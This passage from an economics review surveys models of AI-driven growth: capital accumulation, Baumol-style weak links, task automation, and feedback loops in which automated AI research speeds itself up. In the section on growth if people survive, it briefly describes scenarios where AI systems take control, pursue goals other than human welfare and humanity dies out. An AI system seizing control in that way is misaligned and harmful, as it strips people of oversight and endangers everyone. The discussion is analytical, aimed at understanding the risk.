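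Erdil and Besiroglu's cost calculation doesn't account for how demand would change the price of chips. If every firm wanted digital workers at once, that price would rise, at least until manufacturers built more factories. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run at most about 100 million digital workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labor force. A large expansion would require new chips, so their price under heavy demand matters more than the price of a single chip today.

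The saving rate could rise or fall. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that AI might raise it by making investment more profitable and by concentrating income among people who save a lot. But people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. A fall in the saving rate from 20% to 10% would halve the growth rate in their formula.

The time needed to install capital is a more direct obstacle. When Erdil and Besiroglu let investment add to the stock of digital workers over a few years, the predicted growth rate fell only slightly. They conclude that delays would block explosive growth only if the capital stock adjusted much more slowly than the economy was growing. They cite China as evidence that it can adjust quickly, since China sustained growth of about 10% a year while catching up and reached about 15% at its fastest. Growth of 30% would require doubling that peak with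 the help of AI.

China's experience is weaker evidence that 30% growth is possible than it looks. China was catching up, so it could install equipment and copy methods that already existed in richer countries. A world economy growing by 30% a year would have no richer economy to copy. China's 15% growth was also a one-time peak, and 30% growth would have to continue for years to change the long-run picture. China does show that a large economy can build factories, power stations and cities much faster than the United States does now.

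Another objection is that digital workers produce but do not consume in the way people do. If the world's population doubled, output might double because twice as many people were producing and consuming the same things. With digital workers, growth has to take the form of more or better goods for each person. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this objection is partly right, especially if AI fails to speed up research. They reply that incomes already differ enormously within rich countries, and that raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest would multiply output many times without new technology.

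Their reply works for better housing, food, travel and medical care, which the wealthy have more of. It works less well for goods that are valuable because others lack them, such as the best view in a city. Such goods can't be doubled for everyone, so the objection applies more to how long 30% growth could last than to growth in the early years.

### Growth if people survive

Growiec and Prettner also expect a fully automated economy to approach growth of 20–30% a year. They do not expect it to match the much faster growth in the compute used to train leading AI models. They think fusion power or quantum computing could push growth above the 20–30% range, and shortages of energy, cooling or grid capacity could keep it lower.

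They associate this growth with one scenario, "cornucopia", in which AI systems far more capable than people pursue human welfare. In their other scenarios, AI systems take control and pursue different goals, and humanity dies out immediately or later. Output might keep growing in some of these scenarios, but no people would be alive to benefit.

The high growth rate requires machines to do every essential task, including management and strategic decisions, and this requirement is also one source of the risk. Growiec and Prettner argue that a firm that leaves those decisions to people, who are slower than machines, will lose ground to competitors that do not, so firms that would prefer human control may give it up. In their view, machines would then make the economy's main decisions without anyone having chosen that outcome for society as a whole.

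They ask what a planner acting for humanity would pay to avoid extinction. In their main case, people benefit less and less from extra consumption as they get richer, and the total benefit has an upper limit. Losing all future generations then outweighs the benefit of even very fast growth, so the planner would pay a great deal to reduce a small risk. If no amount of spending can eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all. That preference can change only if the benefit of consumption has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

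## How tasks that only people can do limit growth

The growth rates in the last section require machines that can do every essential task. If people must still do some of these tasks, output depends on how much those people can get done. The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as when it was written, while factories need fewer workers every year to make the same goods. Pay for musicians has to keep up with factory pay or musicians will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

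The same mechanism slows growth. Suppose people want one music lesson with every shirt they buy, and a shirt and a lesson each take an hour of work. If shirtmaking becomes ten times as productive, the pair takes 1.1 hours instead of two, and the economy produces 82% more of both. Another tenfold improvement cuts the time to 1.01 hours and adds only 9%. By then 99% of work goes into lessons.

### Infinite productivity in some tasks

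In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this argument to AI, treating it as capital that replaces labor in a growing range of tasks. In models like theirs, output combines many tasks, and σ now measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, too little of any one task can limit total output.

At σ = 0.5, output is one divided by the average of 1/Yᵢ, where Yᵢ is the output of task i. Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, and 30% of tasks then become infinitely productive. If the people who did those tasks stop working, 1/Yᵢ falls to zero for that 30%, the average falls to 0.7, and output rises to 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If they move to the other 70% of tasks, each remaining task has 1.43 times as many workers, and output rises to 1.43 × 1.43, or about 2.04.

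| Share of tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.04 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

At high levels of automation, most of the gain comes from workers who move to tasks that only people can do, so the right-hand figures depend on whether they can retrain, for example from translation to electrical work.

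The table also shows that automation could continue for generations without speeding up growth. At σ = 0.5, halving the number of tasks that people do quadruples output per worker, once capital is plentiful. If the economy automates 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, output per worker grows by about 2% a year for as long as some of those tasks remain. Growth speeds up only if the economy automates a rising share of the remaining tasks each year, or automates all of them.

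### The switch from partial to full automation

Once machines can do every task in a job, they change from complements to people into substitutes for them. For example, software that drafts contracts complements the lawyer who checks them, until it can check them too. Growiec examines this change in *Automation, Partial and Full*.

An economy of 100 people shows the sequence. Suppose σ between tasks is 0.5, a machine does as much as one person in any task it can do, and wages, measured in units of what one person could produce alone, equal what an extra worker adds to output.

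| Machines | Output if machines can do 90% of tasks | Wage | Output if machines can do all tasks | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 9,000 | 5,263 | 28 | 9,100 | 1 |
| 90,000 | 9,174 | 84 | 90,100 | 1 |

Up to 900 machines, people still do some of the work that machines could do. Each extra machine takes over some of it, so people and machines are substitutes. Past 900, machines do every task they can, and people work only on the last 10%. Adding machines then makes those people scarcer relative to everything else. Wages rise sharply, labor's share of income rises from 10% to 92%, and output approaches a ceiling of 10,000. If machines then become able to do the last tasks, people and machines are substitutes again. With 90,000 machines, that change raises output tenfold and lowers the wage from 84 to 1.

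Jones uses radiologists and Uber drivers to make the same contrast. Software that reads scans can raise radiologists' pay because they also do other work, whereas a self-driving car leaves an Uber driver with no work to do. The example with a wage of 84 also shows why a weak link may not last, since a wage that high gives firms a strong reason to automate the last 10%.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

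In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model firms' incentive to automate and measure automation in US data. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change. In the model, each task can use capital or labor, and the productivity of each varies by task and over time. Firms automate a task when a machine's productivity relative to a worker's exceeds its rental cost relative to the wage, so rising wages lead them to automate more tasks.

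One of their results is that replacing a person with a machine adds nothing to productivity at the time of the switch, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk with a program when each would cost $50,000 a year. The firm saves nothing that year, but if the program improves 3.6% a year faster than clerks do, after 20 years it does about twice as much as a clerk for the same money.

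Jones and Tonetti had to estimate the share of tasks that firms had automated at each date, because no agency records it. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list essential tasks that people could in principle do and judge how far each was automated in each period. For the private business sector, its answers averaged 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These estimates imply that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

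With σ set at 0.3, automating 1% of the remaining tasks raises the productivity of labor by 1.43%. Automating 1.7% of them a year then explains 2.4 percentage points of annual growth in that productivity, slightly more than the measured 2.3. That leaves almost no growth to attribute to people getting better at their tasks or to other improvements. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

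Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving. Capital would have become so abundant in its old tasks that its share of income would have fallen to almost zero, instead of reaching 42%. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in capital and labor do not explain, would have disappeared.

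A weakness of the result is its reliance on the estimated automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti call their "heroic measurement". They report that if the true rate was half as high, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which leaves very little of the result. Changing σ matters less, since the loss from freezing automation is still at least 57% when σ is 0.1. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the AI's answers vary, but repetition would not reveal an error that the AI makes every time.

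### How low the elasticity between tasks is

Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ = 0.3 partly on the capital-labor estimates of Gechert and colleagues. Those estimates include some of the substitution that occurs when firms respond to expensive labor by moving whole tasks to machines, so Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks is even lower. They also point to the share of US income that goes to computers, which rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0% even as computing power grew rapidly. The share should fall in this way if σ is below one.

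Other researchers choose higher values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that calibrated models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67, and uses 0.61 as its baseline for research tasks. These values also come from capital-labor estimates, but without Jones and Tonetti's downward adjustment.

The gain from automation can depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that infinite productivity in all tasks now done by software, about 2% of GDP, would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less at σ = 0.3. For all cognitive labor, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain is just under 20% at σ = 0.3. The same formula gives 89% at σ = 0.61.

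These figures hold everything else fixed, including where people work. If the displaced cognitive workers moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%. The small gains quoted from this exercise include only the first effect of automation, before workers move to other tasks.

### Two simulated futures

To model the long run, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. Research uses goods as well as researchers, so automating production automates research too. Ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of the stock of ideas takes eight times as much spending as the last. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and part of it pays for more research.

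Φ measures the strength of this loop. If output rises by 1% and research spending rises with it, Φ is the percentage by which the resulting ideas eventually raise output per person, including the effect of the machines that the extra output pays for. If Φ is below one, each round of the loop adds less than the last, and lasting growth still depends on a growing population. If Φ is above one, each round adds more than the last and growth explodes.

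Both runs of the model use investment of 20% of output and population growth of 1% a year. In one, machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the private business sector since 1950. In the other, they improve as fast as in the computer sector, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computers |
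|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Long run | 19% a year, after a very long transition | infinite income before 2060 |

In the slower run, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the old trend. Jones's slides from May 2026 have somewhat faster paths, with growth of 13% by 2040 in the computer case. That case starts from a growth rate well above the US average, so it does not describe the present economy. Even so, the explosion takes about 40 years, whereas a simple equation with the same Φ and starting growth rate but no weak links reaches infinity in 23 years.

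Both long-run results in the table assume that the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines eventually do every task, and one in which people always do about 3% of them. Full automation leads to explosive growth in both calibrations. If people keep doing that 3%, growth rises for decades and then falls toward 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the slower calibration, however, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

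A Φ of 0.95 is close to the threshold of one. It assumes that capital's share of income settles at 36%. A share of 38% would push Φ just past one, and a higher σ would also push it past one. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ as the growth of human productivity (0.5%) plus the automation rate times 1/(1 − σ), all divided by a growth rate of 3%. This gives about 1 at σ = 0.3 and 1.3 at σ = 0.5. Even with Φ at 1.3 and growth starting at 2%, the simple equation takes about 170 years to reach infinity, so for this century the pace at which machines improve matters more than whether Φ is above or below one.

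Jones adds that weak links may hold back the benefits of AI more than the dangers, because production requires every essential task, while disrupting one is enough to do harm. For example, an AI that excels at software engineering and little else could still help someone hack the financial system.

### Software that developers write and software that they release

Software development is the best place to look for weak links, because AI tools have spread quickly there and the work leaves a record at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents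 that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits leads to only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by modeling software production as a chain of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with effort such as review. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two inputs. At that elasticity, if a small gain in one stage's output normally raises the next stage's output by half as much, even unlimited code would raise that next stage's output by only 26% without more effort there.

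In such a chain, a tool also helps more when it assists with later steps. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, and it increased lines of code by 228% but releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer also help prepare pull requests, and they increased releases by 20%.

The elasticity of 0.25 is less certain than the drop itself. AI tools may write longer code for the same feature, in which case the 17.3 exaggerates the gain at the start of the chain and makes the later stages look like tighter bottlenecks than they are. The calculation also assumes that human effort at the later stages stayed fixed. If developers put the time they saved into review, some of the extra releases came from that effort, and the true elasticity would be even lower. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured how large either is.

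Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall in the Apple, Google Play, Chrome and SourceForge marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study covers little of the software that companies write for themselves. Its findings also may not carry over to hospitals or building sites, because software is further along with AI than any other field.

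### Why the bottleneck might not last

The historical estimates of σ describe production as firms organized it at the time. Jones and Tonetti treat the ox-drawn plow and the satellite-guided tractor as new ways of doing a fixed task, tilling soil. They leave out the invention of new tasks, partly because adding a task to a chain of complements could lower output. But a firm can also redesign its product so that making it takes less of the slow task. For example, developers might demand code with built-in tests that need only a glance, so that review delays fewer releases. If producers make many changes of this kind, a σ estimated over decades of AI use would be higher than one estimated in its first few years. This is plausible, but so far no study shows it happening.

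Automation could also advance fast enough to overcome the bottleneck. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode under this condition. *Data-Driven Automation* derives a related result for an economy in which data make machines better. As long as σ is not too high relative to the returns to data, machines' productivity in the next task to be automated keeps pace with their gains in the tasks they already do. Automation then spreads toward every task, which outweighs the Baumol effect and raises capital's share of income. The result depends on data eventually making machines good enough at each task, which is the point in dispute.

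On Jones and Tonetti's numbers, with σ at 0.3 and stable income shares, output per worker grows at 1.43 times the automation rate. Growth of 30% a year would require an automation rate of about 21%, which would halve the number of remaining human tasks roughly every three years. At the historical rate of 1.7%, halving takes 41 years.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply from the optimists' side, accepts the model but argues that change will come faster. It forecasts robots that match a typical person at general labor by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It also argues that data ending between 2017 and 2023 miss the change from single-purpose machines to systems that learn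 across tasks, and that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human.

The criticism of the data is fair, since an average over seventy years is weak evidence about a new technology. The forecast for robots goes well beyond the evidence. It assumes that AI will catch up with people at physical tasks as it has at cognitive ones, but sales of humanoid robots in 2025 were in the thousands. The point about the elasticity is only half right, because once people are no longer the scarce input, something else will be, and a low σ makes that input just as binding. Bayesian Investor names energy as the likely candidate. The argument also applies within AI research, where *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human judgment as one of several possible bottlenecks.

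Nobody has identified an essential task that machines can never do. Jones and Tonetti's examples are tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 machines will surpass people at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. Neither forecast is based on measurement. In the slow calibration, it hardly matters this century whether machines ever take over the last 3% of tasks, but in the fast one it determines whether growth explodes or fades in the 2050s.

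Jones and Tonetti's list also includes professional sports, where customers want a person to do the job, as they do with the waiters in Hanson's model. If some work stays human for such reasons, its effect on growth depends on whether the rest of the economy needs more of it to grow.

### Human work that growth does not need

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work with compute. Its account is based on the distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy needs more bottleneck work for growth to continue unhindered. Supplementary work may be valuable, but output can keep growing without more of it. Electricity supply would be an obvious candidate for bottleneck work, and live theater for supplementary work.

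In his production function, the amount of each kind of work done equals the human labor devoted to it plus the number of units that the compute devoted to it can do. People and compute are therefore perfect substitutes within each kind of work, as people and machines are within each task in Jones and Tonetti's model. But output combines the different kinds of work, and some may be hard to replace with others.

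As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, because a shortage there would hold back everything else. It may never automate some supplementary work, since the compute could do more good elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that compute may go instead to uses such as reducing existential risk. Once all the bottleneck work is automated, output becomes a linear function of compute and labor, and growth in compute drives growth in output.

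Wages converge to the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work. If reproducing a surgeon's work takes ten times as much compute as reproducing a clerk's, the surgeon earns ten times as much. Labor's share of income falls toward zero even if everyone keeps a job. If reproducing all human work would take 100 data centers and the economy has 9,900, people earn 1% of income. Their share shrinks as the number of data centers grows, though the value of their work need not fall.

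In both Restrepo's economy and one version of Jones and Tonetti's, people keep some tasks forever. In Jones and Tonetti's version, labor's share of income rises toward 100% and growth fades, while in Restrepo's economy labor's share falls toward zero and growth follows compute. The outcomes differ because Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one between all tasks, which makes every task a bottleneck, so the last human task always holds back the economy. Restrepo lets some human work be optional, and his definition of AGI guarantees that machines can do all the work that is not optional.

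His results describe an economy with abundant compute, and he gives no dates. They also assume that compute can do physical work, which in practice requires robots as well as chips. Running a kindergarten would be supplementary work if parents treated it as one service among many, but a bottleneck if no parent could go to work without it.

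## When automated research speeds itself up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies may automate their own research well before machines can do jobs such as running a kindergarten. AI research is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and nobody has better data on it than the companies. Some of these researchers work at leading AI companies.

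AI research is also unusual because the AI it produces can do more AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". But each improvement may make the next one harder to find, so his conclusion also requires that the machines get better at research fast enough to offset the added difficulty.

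### Why returns to research must exceed one

In Jones's idea production function, the growth rate of A is R^λ × A^(−β), where R is the number of researchers. Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The number of researchers is therefore k × A, where k is a constant, and

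growth rate of A = (k × A)^λ × A^(−β) = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if r = λ/β is above one. If λ and β are equal, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and A grows at a constant rate.

The returns to research, r, measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose r is 1.5 and λ is 1, meaning that twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. Doubling cumulative research then multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many automated researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but with 2.8 times as many researchers it takes only 71% as long as the last one. If r is 0.8, the number of researchers grows only 1.7-fold, so the next doubling takes 15% longer.

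Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 26% if r = 1.5 and falls by 16% if r = 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as an estimate of the recent pace.

| Efficiency, multiple of start | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 32 | 33 | 23 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 111 | 45 | 20 |
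| About 1 million | 737 | 90 | 22 |

At r = 1.5, efficiency would become infinite before the end of the 22nd month. The calculation becomes unrealistic long before then, because the tenth doubling would take about 17 days, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving a model after its main training run, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far that can go.

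Whether growth speeds up depends only on r, but how quickly it speeds up also depends on λ. If researchers working in parallel duplicate so much of each other's work that λ is 0.5, the growth rate at r = 1.5 rises by only 12% per doubling.

A burst of progress is still possible when r is below one. If automation multiplies the research workforce by ten at the outset, with r at 0.8 and λ at 1, progress immediately becomes ten times as fast, then slows by 16% with each doubling of efficiency. It returns to its old pace after about two years. By then efficiency has risen 10,000-fold, compared with about 40-fold over the same period at the old pace. This is a very large level effect, but the faster growth does not sustain itself.

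The initial increase in the workforce could be much larger than tenfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert ability would cost no more to run than present ones, and that the company would use all of its capacity for running models on research, including the part that serves customers.

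### More researchers or better ones

The equation treats every rise in A as an increase in the number of researchers. That fits improvements in inference efficiency, which reduce the compute needed to run a model of a given quality. It fits less well when better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, because the company then has better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume the two are equivalent but acknowledge that this may be wrong.

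*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds it implausible that numbers can always make up for quality, since this would mean that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Gains in efficiency then have the same effect as adding automated researchers, and gains in capability widen the range of work they can do.

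The criticism could support either side. If numbers are a poor substitute for quality, a million copies of a mediocre system may achieve little, which weakens the feedback from inference efficiency. But the feedback from training efficiency would then be stronger, because a more capable system would contribute more than the equation implies.

### Estimates of returns to research

When efficiency, A, grows at a constant rate, economists can estimate r by dividing A's growth rate by the growth rate of research input. This works because λ times the growth rate of research input must then equal β times the growth rate of A.

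The best-known historical data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which covers farming, medicine, computer chips and the whole US economy. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), takes from this research an r of 0.32 for productivity in the whole economy. At that value, each doubling of productivity would take more than four times as long as the last, even if the number of automated researchers rose in step with productivity.

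For chips, the same slides give an r of 5. The research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold over about four decades, or around 7% a year, while the number of transistors per chip grew by about 35% a year, a ratio of about 5. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find while r stays well above one, if each increase in research effort yields a large enough improvement.

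Software is in between. The slides cite estimates of 0.825 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.3 for other software. In early 2025, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The paper concluded from evidence of this kind that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

The most often cited estimates for AI itself come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models excludes values below one, and it does so narrowly.

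These intervals don't account for weaknesses in the data. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the different authors who had published in each field. A language-model researcher may rely on advances in optimization or chip design by people who never publish on language models. If their number grew faster or slower than the number of authors in the field, the estimate of r is wrong. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions that are "shakier than most people realize".

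Chan and colleagues list reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. The estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some improvements, such as the transformer design behind current language models, help only at large scale. Returns would therefore be lower if compute stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use, so r could be higher. The estimates also leave out compute for experiments, and a shortage of it could limit progress even if researchers were plentiful.

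Averaging the central estimates for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with these values, progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow of ideas by 2.6, whereas economists usually expect duplicated work to keep that multiple below two.

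The next table keeps r at 1.39 but changes λ and the starting pace. At the slower starting pace, efficiency triples each year (doubling about every 7.6 months), the rate Cunningham and colleagues use.

| λ | Months until progress is ten times as fast, first doubling in 4.5 months | First doubling in 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 17 | 29 |
| 1 | 23 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 74 |

All these cases accelerate, but the time available to react ranges from about a year and a half to six years.

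### How much a better model adds to research

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI adds to the research that companies carry out now. In September 2026 they set out a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in compute or human staff. It multiplies three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

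(efficiency from research effort) × (research effort from capability) × (capability from efficiency) > 1

The first elasticity is r. If AI did all the research and the number of effective researchers rose in proportion to efficiency, the product of the other two would be one, and the condition would reduce to r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at about one, because efficiency, company staff and computing capacity have all roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Each extra point has come with about 15% more training compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so each point also requires about 15% more algorithmic efficiency.

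A company must raise efficiency by 15% to gain one point, which takes 15% more research effort when r is one. If a model that is one point better raises research effort by more than 15%, each step makes the next one faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised the company's research productivity by more than 15%.

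To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI in engineering. In a survey for the documentation of a model about as recent as Opus 4.8, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

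That figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which amount to only 2–4% per point on the same calculation. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If r were 1.9, at the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that the whole training process becomes ten times as efficient each year. If research inputs still tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%. But research inputs may now be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown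 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs for the same progress would mean a lower r and a higher threshold.

#### A second route to the same number

The gain in research effort can also be estimated from company spending. Older data on the trade-off between training and running models imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to about 15–30% more compute for running AI researchers. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running them, each point raises total research effort by only 1.5–3%. If it spends half, each point raises total effort by 7.5–15%. By this estimate, companies would have to spend at least half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold.

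No company publishes that share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, but it does not separate out the compute used to run AI researchers. The 15–30% figure also combines two studies of different tasks and older models, so this method is no more precise than the survey.

#### Why the gain per point is probably rising

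Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more to research as models improve. GPT-2 was a large advance on GPT-1, but neither could help much with research, while the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made a real difference to researchers. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the first ten points made research 1.5 times as productive and the last six brought the total to four times, the average would still be 9% per point, but the average over the last six would be 16%, just above the threshold.

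Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In tests of choosing between research steps, Anthropic's models matched people half the time in 2025, and a model from April 2026 chose better than people 64% of the time. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. These figures come from the company, which also reports an eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each engineer adds per day. But code is a weak measure of research. In the GitHub data, lines of code rose far more than releases.

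The most direct test of automated research so far is less encouraging. METR measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labor. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought little further gain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then find little more. If this pattern is typical, running many more copies of the same agent adds little, and feedback from cheaper inference is weak. The result comes from a single agent run on one small task, so it is limited evidence about newer models or broader research.

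### Feedback through chips and the rest of the economy

Besides improving its algorithms, a company can get more AI labor by buying more chips or using better ones, and a richer economy can pay for more of both. Davidson and his co-authors combine these sources in a network of sectors, where progress in one sector raises productivity in others. They use "software" to mean the quality of algorithms, which is much narrower than its meaning in Growiec's model. In their equations, AI labor equals algorithmic efficiency times the number of chips times the quality of each chip.

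In the 2025 slides, growth becomes explosive if

0.5 × f_general + f_production + f_algorithms + 5 × f_chips > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI does in that sector. For research on algorithms and on chips, the coefficient on f is r, which the slides round to one for algorithms and put at 5 for chips. For general research, r is 0.32, but the coefficient is about 0.5 because higher productivity also increases capital. If only production is fully automated, the sum is exactly one, which is the AK case, with constant growth.

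| What AI automates | Sum | Explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| All algorithm research, nothing else | 1.0 | No, on the threshold |
| 10% of tasks in every sector | 0.75 | No |
| 14% of tasks in every sector | 1.05 | Yes |
| 21% of chip research, nothing else | 1.05 | Yes |
| All algorithm research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | Yes |

The last row resembles the main simulation in the finished paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In that simulation, full automation of algorithm research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

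The result depends heavily on chip research, which contributes 0.25 of the 0.33 that the other sectors add in the last row. That 0.25 is based on the returns to chip research during the decades of Moore's law. If those returns had fallen to one, and algorithms had the chess program's returns of 0.825, the sum would be only 0.95. Growiec's model omits the chip term because it assumes hardware cannot keep improving. This is one reason it predicts constant growth while the model here predicts an explosion.

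The slides also combine people and AI with an elasticity of substitution of one, so tasks that only people can do slow growth but never cap output, as in Hanson's model. If tasks were strong complements, automating 14% of them would have a much smaller effect. The 2026 paper addresses this by requiring automation to spread quickly. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks then do not overturn the result, so the forecast depends on how fast automation spreads as well as how far.

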